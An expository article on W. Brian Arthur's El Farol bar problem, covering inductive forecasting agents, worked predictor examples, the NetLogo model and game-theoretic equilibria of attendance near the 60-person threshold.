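# The El Farol bar problem: inductive agents, crowding, and the coordination of recharging

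## The bar problem and Arthur's case for inductive reasoning

The El Farol bar problem is a model of crowding that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. People each decide, without consulting one another, whether to spend an evening at a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. The right choice depends on how many others come, which nobody can know in advance. Economists, physicists and computer scientists have since used the problem to study how independent decision-makers share something scarce, and researchers have adapted it to drones and electric cars that compete for places to recharge.

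El Farol is a real bar on Canyon Road in Santa Fe, New Mexico, where a musician from Galway, Gerry Carty, played Irish music on Thursday nights in 1988. The bar was cramped and no fun when crowded. In the *Foreword to The Minority Game* (2004), Arthur wrote that he wondered each week whether it was worth going, and knew that others were wondering too. He reduced the situation to a computer program in 1992 and presented it in January 1994 at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, in a session on complexity that Paul Krugman chaired. Economists received it politely but, by Arthur's account, did not quite know what to make of it. Physicists took to it faster, after Arthur's colleague Per Bak began faxing the manuscript to friends.

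### The rules

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, considers 100 people who each decide independently every week whether to go to a bar on a certain night. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. An agent (a decision-maker in the model) goes if it expects fewer than 60 and stays home if it expects more than 60. Agents do not talk or make deals beforehand, and their own past visits do not affect their choices. They know only the attendance in each past week.

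The threshold is an attendance of 60, above which going is not worth it. Arthur does not say what an agent should do if it expects exactly 60, and later versions of the problem differ on this case. The economist Martin Shubik, restating the problem in 2009, let the agents enjoy the evening with "60 or fewer" present. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), in which language models play the bar-goers, counts a bar at exactly its limit of 70% as overcrowded. A programmer has to choose one rule, but the choice moves the limit by only one person in a hundred and should have little effect on the crowd's behaviour.

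Arthur's rule also contains no payoffs. An agent goes to the bar if it forecasts fewer than 60 people, whether the forecast is 59 or 5. Arthur remarked in the preprint that utility need not differ much above and below 60, but he left the remark out of the published version. Treating the bar as a game requires payoffs, either as numbers or as symbols. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) assigns a benefit to an uncrowded visit and a penalty to a crowded one. In *Steering Emergent Behavior*, an uncrowded visit earns 10, a crowded one loses 2, and staying home earns 1.

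The sizes of these payoffs matter once agents think in probabilities. If *p* is the chance that the bar will be uncrowded, going earns 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 1 for staying home whenever *p* is above one quarter. Such an agent should go even if it thinks a crowded bar is twice as likely as an uncrowded one. Arthur's agent predicts a single attendance figure and would stay home whenever that figure was above 60.

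Arthur saw the bar as one example of a wider class of problems. The 1994 paper mentions lunch rooms at noon and, more broadly, "other commons or coordination problems with limits to desired coordination", situations in which people want company up to a point. Ten years later he described the class as anything people must commit to in advance that becomes less rewarding as more of them commit, and he included financial trades. Willemien Kets, in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, treats the bar as a toy version of a still wider question, how people divide a scarce resource. Committing in advance matters because someone who can look through the lunch-room door, see the queue and come back in half an hour can see the crowd before deciding, and so does not face the bar problem.

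### Why a shared forecast defeats itself

Suppose that all 100 agents own the same forecasting device. Arthur described it to the physicist Sean Carroll, in *W. Brian Arthur on Complexity Economics*, as a little plastic gadget on everybody's desk. If the gadget shows 74, nobody goes. If it shows 15, everybody goes. Write *F* for the number on the display and *A* for the attendance that follows:

- if *F* is below 60, all 100 agents go, and *A* = 100;
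- if *F* is above 60, all 100 stay home, and *A* = 0.

A forecast is correct only if *A* = *F*. Any forecast below 60 is wrong because attendance will be 100, and any forecast above 60 is wrong because attendance will be 0. A forecast of exactly 60 also fails, because agents who break the tie in the same way will again all go or all stay. The gadget therefore cannot display a correct number from 0 to 100, even with more data or a faster processor.

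Forecasters don't usually face a problem this severe. Announcing a prediction often changes what people do, but *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) points out that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions, at least one correct prediction exists in principle. For example, if a forecast of *F* brought out 100 − *F* people, a forecast of 50 would come true. Any response without jumps has such a point, because a continuous curve of attendance against forecast, drawn between 0 and 100, has to meet the line on which the two are equal. At El Farol, attendance drops from 100 to 0 at the threshold, so the curve never meets that line. *The El Farol Bar Problem*, a page on Arthur's website, compares the situation to the Liar's Paradox, the sentence that is false if it is true.

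Arthur's target was rational expectations, an assumption economists had found useful. Under it, everyone forecasts with the same method, and the analyst looks for the method whose forecasts prove right on average once everyone acts on them. The assumption had bothered Arthur for some time, because if even one person couldn't work out the proper forecast, the outcome would shift and everyone else would have a reason to deviate too. The bar problem made the difficulty plain, because a shared method fails there even when everyone can work out the forecast.

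If a forecast that everyone shares proves itself wrong, agents have to disagree, and Kets concludes that any stationary state must involve lasting differences between them. Even on a good night, a large share of the agents will also find that their forecast was wrong. If 59 people go to the bar, they were right to expect fewer than 60, but the 41 who stayed home were wrong to expect more than 60. If 61 go, they were wrong and the 39 at home were right. If exactly 60 go, both groups were wrong.

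### Two ways for deduction to fail

Arthur uses "deductive reasoning" to mean deriving a conclusion from well-defined premises by perfect logical steps. Economists have traditionally modeled people as doing a great deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to compute the best one. Arthur gave two reasons why this model fails as problems become complicated.

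One is limited reasoning power. A person can find the perfectly rational way to play tic-tac-toe, but Arthur held that nobody finds one for checkers, let alone chess or go. Herbert Simon studied this limit, and in the 1950s he introduced the term "bounded rationality" for a programme of replacing the ideal agent with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have.

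The other reason deduction fails is that an agent's result can depend on what other agents do. The agent can then deduce its best move only if it knows how the others will behave, and the usual way to get that knowledge is to assume that they are perfectly rational. If that assumption is unsafe, the agent has to guess what the others believe, including what they believe about everyone else's beliefs, and deduction no longer has shared premises to start from. Arthur's longer 1992 paper, *On Learning and Adaptation in the Economy*, places both failures at a "problem complexity boundary" beyond which the standard economic method stops working.

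The bar problem belongs almost entirely to the second kind, although the title of the 1994 paper suggests otherwise. Comparing a forecast with 60 is easy, but past attendance figures support many reasonable forecasts, and even an agent with unlimited computing power would not know which ones the other 99 had chosen.

At the 1994 meeting, the economist who discussed the paper was irritated and objected that the problem did have a solution, because the bar-goers could toss coins. He was describing a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. Agents using mixed strategies choose at random with fixed probabilities, and in a Nash equilibrium no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If everyone goes with a probability near 0.6, everyone can expect an attendance near 60 without contradiction. Arthur had thought of this and considered it beside the point. He argued that every game has at least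 one equilibrium in mixed strategies, so defining the bar problem as a game would lose the question he cared about, which was how to proceed when there is no deductive solution.

The discussant's objection does narrow Arthur's claim. Arthur's argument that forecasts defeat themselves applies only to a single number that everyone acts on in the same way, so it does not rule out a shared random rule. Still, tossing a coin makes sense for an agent only if the other 99 also toss coins with the right odds. If they go slightly too rarely, the agent does best by going every week. To deduce that it should toss a coin, an agent must therefore assume that the others have also reasoned correctly, and Arthur's complaint was that it cannot assume this.

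### Induction as a working method

Arthur proposed that people use inductive reasoning in complicated or ill-defined situations, such as deciding whether to go to the bar. By this he meant that they act on the working hypothesis that has done best so far and replace it when it fails.

Arthur illustrates inductive reasoning with chess. A player studies the board, recalls how the opponent has played before and looks for a pattern. The player might see a Caro-Kann defence, a standard opening for Black, or a resemblance to a game that Botvinnik and Vidmar played in 1936. The player may keep several such guesses in mind and deduce from them what should follow over the next few moves, but each deduction is only as good as the guess behind it. When the opponent's moves stop fitting a guess, the player drops it and forms another.

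Agents keep a hypothesis because it has worked, though they cannot know that it is correct, and they discard it only after it has failed repeatedly. Arthur contrasted this with the standard economic treatment of learning, in which all agents share one model and only adjust its parameters. His agents hold different models, and each agent holds several. In the bar problem, these models are predictors, rules that forecast the next attendance figure from past ones.

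Arthur relied on psychology for the claim that people actually reason inductively. He cited De Groot's work on chess players, and Julian Feldman for the observation that people tend to keep many hypotheses in mind and act on the most plausible. He ran no experiment on human bar-goers, so the paper's own evidence concerns only what a crowd does if its members reason inductively.

Philosophers associate induction with a different problem, which Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*. David Hume asked what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because past loaves have. Logic alone can't justify the inference, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience can't justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

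Arthur asks how people choose among expectations in practice and sets aside the question of justification. Attendance at the bar, unlike whether Hume's bread nourishes, depends on what people expect, so a pattern in past attendance can disappear because people have noticed it.

### Why Arthur ran a simulation

Arthur used a computer simulation to see what 100 inductive agents do together. His program is an early example of agent-based simulation, in which the modeller gives many agents their own rules and observes what they produce together. Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, stress that the modeller does not specify the overall outcome beforehand. Arthur wrote rules for individual agents, and none of those rules set the bar's total attendance.

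Arthur would have had trouble proving the result instead, because the hypotheses that agents trust this week determine the attendance, which then alters the hypotheses they trust next week. Each of the 100 agents tracks its own set of hypotheses, and Arthur judged the mathematics difficult for most such sets. Economists often avoid such difficulties by assuming that all agents are identical and solving for one of them. That doesn't work here, because 100 identical forecasters would all go or all stay home.

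Axtell and Farmer describe each simulation run as a "sufficiency theorem": if agents start in states *S* and follow behaviours *B*, then after *N* interactions they will be in states *S′* = *B*(*S*, *N*). The run shows that these states and behaviours are enough to produce that outcome. It does not show that others would fail to produce it, or that the same behaviours would produce it from a different starting state, so modellers run many variations. Arthur varied the kinds of predictors and the number that each agent held, which gave broader evidence but not a general proof. Ten years later, Zambrano (2004) modelled the bar as a game and worked out mathematically where the agents' inductive method leads.

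## How Arthur's agents forecast, choose and revise

Each agent in Arthur's simulation has its own set of *k* predictors. Every week, it acts only on the forecast of the predictor that has been most accurate so far, which Arthur calls the active predictor. It keeps scoring the others so that it can switch to one of them later.

### One week as an algorithm

Write *A*(*t*) for the attendance in week *t*, *F*(*t*) for a predictor's forecast of it, and *E* for the predictor's average miss over recent weeks. A week then runs as follows:

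1. For each of its *k* predictors, the agent computes a forecast from the past *d* weeks: *F*(*t*) = *f*(*A*(*t*−1), …, *A*(*t*−*d*)).
2. The agent takes the predictor with the smallest *E* as its active predictor.
3. It goes if the active forecast is below 60 and stays home if it is above 60.
4. The program counts the agents who went, which gives *A*(*t*).
5. The agent works out the miss |*A*(*t*) − *F*(*t*)| for every predictor it holds, used or not, and updates each *E*.

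Arthur wrote that agents update the "accuracies" of their predictors but gave no formula, so the miss in step 5 is one reasonable choice of score.

In Arthur's general account of induction, people can discard a failed idea and invent a new one, but each agent in his bar experiments can revise only by switching to another of the *k* predictors it received at the start.

### Arthur's example, recalculated

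Arthur printed an invented attendance record to show what predictors look like. It runs 44, 78, 56, 15, 23, 67, 84, 34, 45, 76, 40, 56, 22, 35, with the latest week last. He listed some predictors with their forecasts for the following week. His preprint includes a predictor that always forecasts 67, which the published version leaves out.

The table shows each forecast, recalculated, and its average miss over the last five weeks. For example, an agent that always expected the previous week's figure would have forecast 45, 76, 40, 56 and 22 for the five weeks in which 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35 people came. Its misses would have been 31, 36, 16, 34 and 13, an average of 26.

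| Predictor | Forecast for next week | Choice | Average miss, last five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | go | 26.0 |
| Mirror image of last week around 50 | 100 − 35 = 65 | stay | 21.2 |
| Average of the last four weeks | (40 + 56 + 22 + 35) / 4 = 38 | go | 18.3 |
| Trend over the last eight weeks | 27 | go | 21.5 |
| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | go | 21.2 |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | stay | 26.0 |
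| Always 67 | 67 | stay | 24.8 |

Two of these forecasts differ from Arthur's. He gives 49 for the four-week average, but that is the average of the last eight weeks. He gives 29 for the trend, but a straight line fitted by least squares to the last eight weeks gives 27. The line falls by 4.83 people a week and passes through the mean of 49 at the middle of that period, 4.5 weeks before next week, so its forecast is 49 − 4.5 × 4.83. Neither slip changes a decision, because all four numbers are below 60.

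Arthur called the predictors that repeat an earlier week's attendance "cycle detectors". If attendance repeated every five weeks, the "same as five weeks ago" predictor would always be exactly right.

All seven predictors do worse on this record than a flat guess of 50 every week, which would have missed by 17 on average. An agent still uses the best predictor it has to make its choice, even if that predictor is poor.

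### Three agents, two choices

Take three agents who each hold three of these predictors:

- Agent 1 holds last week's figure, the four-week average and the constant 67. The four-week average has the smallest miss, so the agent forecasts 38 and goes.
- Agent 2 holds last week's figure, the mirror image and the five-week cycle detector. The mirror image has the smallest miss, so the agent forecasts 65 and stays home.
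- Agent 3 holds the trend, the five-week cycle detector and the constant 67. The trend has the smallest miss, so the agent forecasts 27 and goes.

All three have seen the same attendance figures and follow the same routine, and they still disagree, because they hold different predictors.

Now suppose that 30 people come. Agents 1 and 3 enjoyed the evening and keep their active predictors. Agent 2 stayed home and missed an uncrowded evening. Its mirror-image forecast was off by 35, while last week's figure would have been off by only 5. Over the latest five weeks, the mirror image has missed by an average of 24.0 and last week's figure by 20.8, so Agent 2 switches to last week's figure. Its new forecast is 30, so it will go next week. If it had kept the mirror image, it would have forecast 70 and stayed home again.

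Next week all three agents will go, because their forecasts are 36, 30 and 30. A quiet night improves the scores of predictors that gave low forecasts, and agents who act on low forecasts go to the bar and fill it.

### What counts as accurate

Scoring by distance can reward a forecast that leads the agent to the wrong choice. In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet, Marsili and Ottino give an example in which 59 agents attend. A forecast of 61 is closer than a forecast of 5, but an agent following it would have stayed home when it should have gone. They argue that agents should score a predictor by whether following it leads to the right choice.

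The two kinds of score can disagree on Arthur's own record. An agent might hold only two predictors, last week's figure and the constant 67. Over the last five weeks, the constant missed by 24.8 on average and last week's figure by 26.0, so an agent that scores by distance would forecast 67 and stay home. But the constant was on the right side of 60 in only one of those weeks, compared with three for last week's figure, so an agent that counts correct choices would forecast 35 and go.

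In *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar*, Cohen and Restrepo (2023) call the scoring rule a meta-strategy. They find that it changes how the whole crowd behaves, including whether attendance settles away from the threshold.

How far back the agents look seems to matter less, at least for predictors of Arthur's kind. Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues compared agents that add up a predictor's whole record with agents that use whichever predictor would have worked best last week, in *Volatility and Agent Adaptability in a Self-Organizing Market*. Agents that use the whole record are slower to switch predictors, because one bad week doesn't cancel many good ones. The results were similar, although attendance clustered more tightly when agents used the whole record.

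### Arthur's experiments

For his experiments, Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, copied each one many times to make what he called an "alphabet soup", and gave each of the 100 agents *k* of them at random. He mentions 6, 12 and 23 as values of *k*. He didn't remove useless predictors, because an agent that has a better one won't act on them.

The simulation is deterministic once the program has assigned the agents their predictors and set the starting attendance record. Running it again with the same predictors and record produces the same sequence of weekly attendance figures. Bar-goers in the mixed-strategy equilibrium randomise every week, whereas Arthur's agents switch between fixed rules, and any irregularity in his attendance figures comes from this switching.

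Arthur reported that no cycle lasted when agents held cycle detectors. Suppose the bar has been filling up every third week. Agents whose three-week detectors have done well will expect a crowd on the next such night and stay home, so the crowd doesn't appear. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* likewise credits the diversity of predictors with preventing wasteful periodic cycles.

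A later simulation suggests that cycles may not vanish completely. In *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol*, Atilgan and Atilgan used a pool much like Arthur's, made up of cycle detectors, plain averages, weighted averages and trends. Cycle detectors were about a quarter of the pool, but they made up two thirds of the predictors in use when agents scored predictors by closeness, and 90% when agents kept a running count of successes. They think this hints that cycles remain in the attendance data. But their agents could all choose from the entire pool, while Arthur's held small random samples. With more overlap, more agents react to a pattern together, which could create new cycles as well as destroy old ones.

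Arthur's main result was that average attendance always converged to 60 across all his variations. On average, 40% of the active predictors forecast attendance above 60 and 60% forecast attendance below it. The published evidence is thin, since the paper has only one chart of 100 weeks and no table of averages.

The 40/60 split also adds little to the finding that attendance averages 60. Each agent has one active predictor and goes exactly when that predictor's forecast is below 60. Leaving aside forecasts of exactly 60, attendance is therefore the number of active predictors with forecasts below 60, so an average attendance of 60 and an average split of 40/60 are the same fact.

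### An ecology of predictors

In Arthur's runs, the predictors that made up the split never stopped changing. An agent that uses the four-week average this month may use a cycle detector next month, while another agent switches the other way. Arthur compared the result to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go.

Arthur called the set of active predictors an ecology, a term he took from the computer scientist John Holland. A predictor's accuracy depends on the predictors other agents are using, just as how well a species is adapted depends on the other species around it. The rule "same as last week" does well while attendance changes slowly. But if most agents adopt it, they all go to the bar after a quiet week and all stay home after a crowded one, which makes the rule's forecasts badly wrong.

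So no predictor stays the best permanently, and Arthur called the agents' beliefs "temporarily fulfilled". By contrast, a standard learning problem, such as estimating the bias of a coin, has a fixed answer, and more data brings the learner closer to it.

Arthur gave only an informal argument for why the balance should sit at 60, and said that making it exact looked difficult. He conceded that his agents' predictors were "clunky". He guessed that using evolving predictors would not change the result in any important way, and other researchers later tested that guess.

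### Conditions for the result

The predictors must be able to produce forecasts both above and below the threshold of 60. If every predictor forecast attendance below 60, all 100 agents would go every week, and none would have a better predictor to switch to. If every predictor forecast attendance above 60, the bar would stay empty.

Enough agents need at least one usable predictor on each side of 60, but the predictors do not have to be evenly split. Arthur noted that many of them could lean towards high forecasts without changing the result, because agents stop using the ones that fail. In the worked example, three of the seven forecasts were above 60 and four were below, which is enough for agents to disagree.

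Arthur never published his full list of predictors, and Challet and colleagues regard the choice of list as a key issue. A predictor that uses only last week's figure assigns one of 101 forecasts (0 to 100) to each of 101 possible attendances, so there are 101<sup>101</sup> such predictors, a number with more than 200 digits. Most would look absurd to a person, forecasting, for example, 12 after an attendance of 40 but 93 after an attendance of 41. Arthur picked a few dozen predictors that a bar-goer might plausibly think of, and somebody else would have picked different ones. Çetiner (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of Different Expectation Models for the El Farol Bar*, attributes the variety of later models of the bar to the missing coding details.

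### What happens if everyone holds the same predictors

Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if all agents shared the same set of predictors. Attendance figures are public, so a predictor earns the same score in every agent's set. Agents with identical sets will therefore rank their predictors identically and act on the same one, so every week all 100 go or all 100 stay home.

We can see this by running Arthur's printed record forward. Suppose every agent has all seven predictors from the table and scores them by their average miss over the latest five weeks. In the first week, everyone uses the four-week average, forecasts 38 and goes. After that attendance of 100, the five-week cycle detector has the best score and forecasts 40, so everyone goes again. The predictor that repeats last week's figure then scores best, so everyone forecasts 100 and nobody comes. The week after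 that, the agents return to the five-week cycle detector, forecast 22 and all go.

These agents have seven forecasting rules between them and revise their choice almost every week, but they do no better than the owners of the shared forecasting gadget, because having several rules helps an agent only if other agents have different ones.

Many agents can move together well before their sets of predictors become identical. Johnson, Hart and Hui, in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, estimate how many agents act on the same predictor at once. If each of *N* agents draws *k* different predictors from a pool of *V*, each has a probability of *k*/*V* of holding the predictor that currently ranks first. Everyone who holds it uses it, so about *Nk*/*V* agents move together. With 100 agents and a pool of 60, that is 10 agents when *k* is 6, 20 when it is 12, 38 when it is 23,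 and all 100 when it is 60. In the simulations by Johnson, Jarvis and colleagues, as agents' sets grew more alike, attendance tended to fall in peaks on either side of the threshold rather than near it.

The answer depends on agents choosing in the same way. Atilgan and Atilgan gave every agent the whole pool of predictors, but under one of their rules an agent kept its predictor until it failed and then picked another at random. The random picks spread the agents across different predictors even though they all had the same options. With enough memory, average attendance under this rule came close to the threshold.

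### The NetLogo version

Many later studies start from William Rand and Uri Wilensky's version of the bar in NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based simulation. *El Farol* (Wilensky and Rand, 2015) describes the edition that accompanies their textbook. The model keeps Arthur's weekly routine but replaces his hand-made predictors with random ones, following a design by David Fogel and colleagues.

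A predictor in this model, which NetLogo users call a strategy, is a list of weights. The agent multiplies each past attendance by its weight and adds the results to a constant:

*F*(*t*) = *c* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*A*(*t*−1) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*A*(*t*−2) + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub>*A*(*t*−*m*)

The program draws each weight at random between −1 and 1 when the simulation starts and never changes it. The user sets the number of strategies per agent, the memory length *m* and the overcrowding threshold with sliders.

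Each week an agent tests all its strategies on the past *m* weeks, adds up each one's absolute errors and uses the strategy with the smallest total. The program has to store 2*m* weeks of attendance because testing a strategy on the attendance *m* weeks ago requires data from the *m* weeks before that. The program fills the initial record with random numbers. An agent goes to the bar if its forecast is at or below the threshold of 60. Wilensky and Rand remark that a perfectly rational patron of their bar would go every week, since the model has no penalty for a crowded evening. Their agents try only to predict attendance well.

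Several of Arthur's predictors are special cases of the formula. "Same as last week" puts a weight of 1 on last week and 0 on every other week. The four-week average puts 0.25 on each of the last four weeks. The eight-week trend is also a fixed weighted sum, with weights that rise evenly from −0.25 on the oldest week to 0.5 on the latest. The mirror image around 50 needs a weight of −1 on last week and a constant of 100. In the code that Wilensky posted as *El Farol* on the Modeling Commons website, a comment multiplies the constant by 100, but the line that runs adds it without multiplying, as a number between −1 and 1. The constant therefore shifts a forecast by at most one person, so the code can't produce the mirror image or a flat forecast of 67.

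Random weights almost never produce rules as simple as Arthur's, and they tend to forecast too small a crowd, a bias that most of his rules don't have. If attendance has been steady, a sensible forecast requires weights that add up to about 1, but weights drawn evenly between −1 and 1 add up to 0 on average. Scoring corrects this bias only if the agent has other strategies to switch to.

The bias is easiest to see with one strategy per agent and a memory of one week. An agent then goes if its weight times last week's attendance is no more than 60. After an attendance of 100, this holds for every weight up to 0.6, so about 80 agents go. If the calculation is repeated, attendance settles at about 85, and the same 15 or so people stay home every week. No forecast can exceed last week's attendance by more than one person, and most are far below it, so the predictors do not meet Arthur's condition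 of covering both sides of the threshold well enough.

A lecture on the course site Complexity Explorer showed a slightly modified copy of the model running with these settings, and the bar was overcrowded every week. With ten strategies and the same one-week memory, attendance swung between a full bar and an almost empty one. With ten strategies and ten weeks of memory, it stayed much closer to 60. Each of these results came from a single demonstration run. Rand and Stonedahl's *The El Farol Bar Problem and Computational Effort* reports 30 runs of 500 weeks with ten strategies and ten weeks of memory. Average attendance over the last 100 weeks was 57.69, a little below Arthur's 60.

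The models also differ in how agents come to act alike. Arthur's agents draw their predictors from a common pool, so many of them hold exactly the same one. In NetLogo each strategy is a fresh random draw, so no two agents are likely to share one. Giving agents more strategies can still bring their forecasts together. Cohen and Restrepo studied a close relative of the NetLogo model, without the constant and with squared errors. They showed that as the number of strategies per agent grows without limit, each agent finds one that is nearly the best possible for the recent record. Only one set of weights is best, so the agents all make almost the same forecast and the bar is either full or empty, which is the outcome Arthur's closing question was about, even though these agents never shared a predictor.

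Wilensky and Rand invite users to restrict the weights to rules like Arthur's, such as repeating last week's attendance or averaging recent weeks. With only a few such rules available, agents would again hold identical predictors, and the number of rules would limit how differently they could act.

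## Why attendance averages near the threshold and how far it swings

Arthur's agents brought average attendance close to 60 although none of them was aiming at a total. Game theory offers a way to judge that result by identifying the attendance patterns that no agent has a reason to change. This requires payoffs, which Arthur's rules don't include. Suppose an agent gets *g* for an uncrowded evening at the bar, *b* for a crowded one and *s* for staying home, where *g* > *s* > *b*. Whitehead (2008) sets up the bar this way in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, and the formulas there count exactly 60 people as uncrowded.

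### Regulars and people who never go

Suppose the same 60 people go every week and the other 40 never do. Each regular earns *g* and would earn only *s* by staying home. Each of the other 40 earns *s* and would earn only *b* as the 61st visitor. Nobody gains by being the only one to change, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is a pure equilibrium because no agent randomises.

Any 60 of the 100 agents can be the regulars. Whitehead gives the number of such equilibria as 100!/(60! × 40!), which is about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Attendance is exactly 60 every week in all of them. They are unequal because the other 40 agents never enjoy an evening at the bar, although they have the same tastes as the regulars.

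Some equilibria lie in between. For example, 50 agents might always go while each of the other 50 goes with a probability of just under 0.2. This assumes that a crowded evening is worse than staying home by the same amount that an uncrowded one is better. Average attendance is again close to 60, and the weekly variation comes only from the 50 agents who randomise.

### When everyone randomises

One equilibrium treats all agents alike. Each goes with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. An agent will randomise only if going and staying home are equally good, since otherwise it would always choose the better one. Write *q* for the chance that a visitor finds the bar uncrowded, which happens when at most 59 of the other 99 agents go. Going is worth *qg* + (1 − *q*)*b* on average, and setting this equal to *s* gives

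*q* = (*s* − *b*)/(*g* − *b*).

The payoffs therefore determine *q*, which in turn determines *p*. As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the chance of an uncrowded bar falls steadily from 1 to 0, so exactly one value of *p* gives the required *q*. The table shows the results for three sets of payoffs. The last row applies the payoffs from *Steering Emergent Behavior* to Arthur's bar.

| *g* | *s* | *b* | Chance *q* that a visitor finds room | Probability *p* of going | Average attendance | Visits that end in a crowd |
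|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 53.7 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 60.1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 63.3 | 75% |

Average attendance changes by only about ten people between the first row and the last, but the share of spoiled visits rises from one in ten to three in four. When people choose independently, attendance stays within a fairly narrow range, so shifting the average by a few people moves most of that range across the threshold. It is therefore hard to tell from an average near 60 how often the bar is crowded.

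The equilibrium also gives agents a low payoff. Each agent is indifferent between going and staying home, so it earns *s* on average, the same as if the bar didn't exist. With the payoffs in the last row, that is 1 per week, compared with an average of 6.4 when 60 regulars go and 40 stay home. If everyone went with probability 0.5, the average would be about 5.4, but a single agent could then earn about 9.7 by going every week. If enough agents noticed this, the bar would fill up again.

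### Arthur's 60/40 remark

Arthur himself wrote that if agents are only trying to predict attendance, it is a Nash equilibrium for each of them to forecast a crowd of more than 60 with probability 0.4 and a smaller one with probability 0.6. Whether this is right depends on how the game is defined.

If every agent goes with probability 0.6, a visitor has a 51% chance of finding room. If agents care about their evenings, the indifference formula makes this an equilibrium only when (*s* − *b*)/(*g* − *b*) is also 0.51. Staying home must then be worth about halfway between a crowded evening and an uncrowded one, which Arthur's paper does not require.

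The remark is more accurate in a game where agents care only about forecasting well. Zambrano (2004) defines such a game in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*. Each agent forecasts attendance as a number from 0 to 100 and loses a point for each person its forecast is off by. Its best forecast is therefore the median, the value that attendance is as likely to exceed as to fall below. An agent will randomize between forecasting 60, which sends it to the bar, and 61, which keeps it home, only if attendance is as likely to be above 60 as not.

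If each agent goes with probability exactly 0.6, attendance is at most 60 in 54% of weeks, so every agent would do best to forecast 60, and all would go. Forecasts of 60 and 61 do equally well when the probability is about 0.605. If a forecast of 60 keeps an agent home, the two forecasts are 59 and 60 and the probability is about 0.595. Arthur's figure is therefore right to within a percentage point, provided that the forecasts lie next to the threshold. An agent that forecasts 90 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6 also splits 40/60, but it predicts badly and would do better by changing its forecasts.

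### Does an equilibrium count as a deductive solution?

Arthur claimed that the problem has "no deductively rational solution". Zambrano sharpens the coin-tossing objection that Arthur addressed in 1994. The prediction game has no equilibrium in which every agent makes a definite forecast, which is Arthur's point about shared forecasts. But it does have equilibria in which agents randomise.

An equilibrium describes a state of rest but doesn't explain how people reach it. Classical game theory assumes that players will coordinate on one of the equilibria, but Kets considers it far from clear that people would converge on one even if they faced the decision every Thursday. Similarly, right after his 60/40 remark, Arthur wrote that he thought it did not explain how agents with realistic, subjective reasoning could approximate that outcome.

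Agents also have to settle on the same equilibrium. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, examines this difficulty in a close relative of the bar problem. No pure equilibrium stands out from the others, so agents who can't talk beforehand have no way to pick one. The equilibrium in which everyone randomises with the same probability does stand out, because it is symmetric, and agents who know that all of them are rational and in the same position could deduce it. But an agent that can outsmart the others gets a higher payoff than this equilibrium offers, so it has a reason to look for patterns in their behaviour. It also has no reason to randomise with the equilibrium probability itself, because in equilibrium going every week gives it the same expected payoff.

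Arthur's claim holds for the bar he described, where agents know only past attendance and, without known payoffs, can't work out whether the right probability is 0.54 or 0.63. It is too strong for a bar with known payoffs and agents who can rely on one another's reasoning.

### The pull towards 60

Arthur offered an informal explanation of how attendance gets close to 60. If 70% of the active predictors forecast more than 60 for a long time, only about 30 people will come. Predictors that forecast about 30 will then look accurate, agents will switch to them, and more people will go. The reverse happens when too many predictors forecast low.

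The argument correctly predicts the direction of the correction but doesn't limit its size. If many agents switch to a forecast of 30 at once, the next crowd can be far above 60. Zambrano obtained Arthur's original code and found signs of this in a run of 10,000 weeks. Attendance crossed its median 7,901 times, compared with about 5,000 expected if the weeks were in random order, so a crowded week was usually followed by a quiet one. The mean was 59.07, below the 60 that Arthur reported, and the median was 60.

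The code also includes the scoring rule that the 1994 paper left out. A predictor's score is a weighted average of its previous score and its latest miss, so older misses count for less. Zambrano used this rule to turn Arthur's informal account into a proof about the prediction game. An agent that picks the predictor with the lowest score acts as if it believed that the future will resemble the past, especially the recent past. Agents who always respond best to such beliefs have no systematic regret, meaning that they would not have expected to gain by replacing one forecast with another every time they made it. Their average behaviour then approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which agents may respond to shared signals and none gains by ignoring its own. In the prediction game, every such equilibrium has a median of about 60, and Zambrano puts the mean within one person of it.

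That result is about long-run frequencies. The agents don't learn one another's strategies, their beliefs never settle, and they never start to randomise.

Challet and colleagues think the average has a much simpler explanation. If agents draw their predictors at random from all possible ones, a forecast is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Sixty of those 101 numbers are below 60, so each agent goes about 59.4% of the time and attendance averages about 59. The average would be the same if agents never scored their predictors, so it doesn't depend on learning.

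This argument doesn't fully apply to Arthur's simulation, in which agents had hand-picked rules and scoring corrected any bias in those rules. Still, if agents that learn nothing can reach the same average, the average is weak evidence that inductive reasoning coordinates a crowd well. Attendance that stays close to 60 from week to week would be better evidence.

### The capacity-matching rule as a benchmark

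The simplest baseline is the capacity-matching rule, under which each agent goes independently with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. At Arthur's bar that is 60/100 = 0.6. The rule uses no forecasts, memory or payoffs, but agents have to know both numbers.

Attendance then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Its mean is 100 × 0.6 = 60 and its variance is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 4.9. Between 55 and 65 people come in roughly three weeks out of four.

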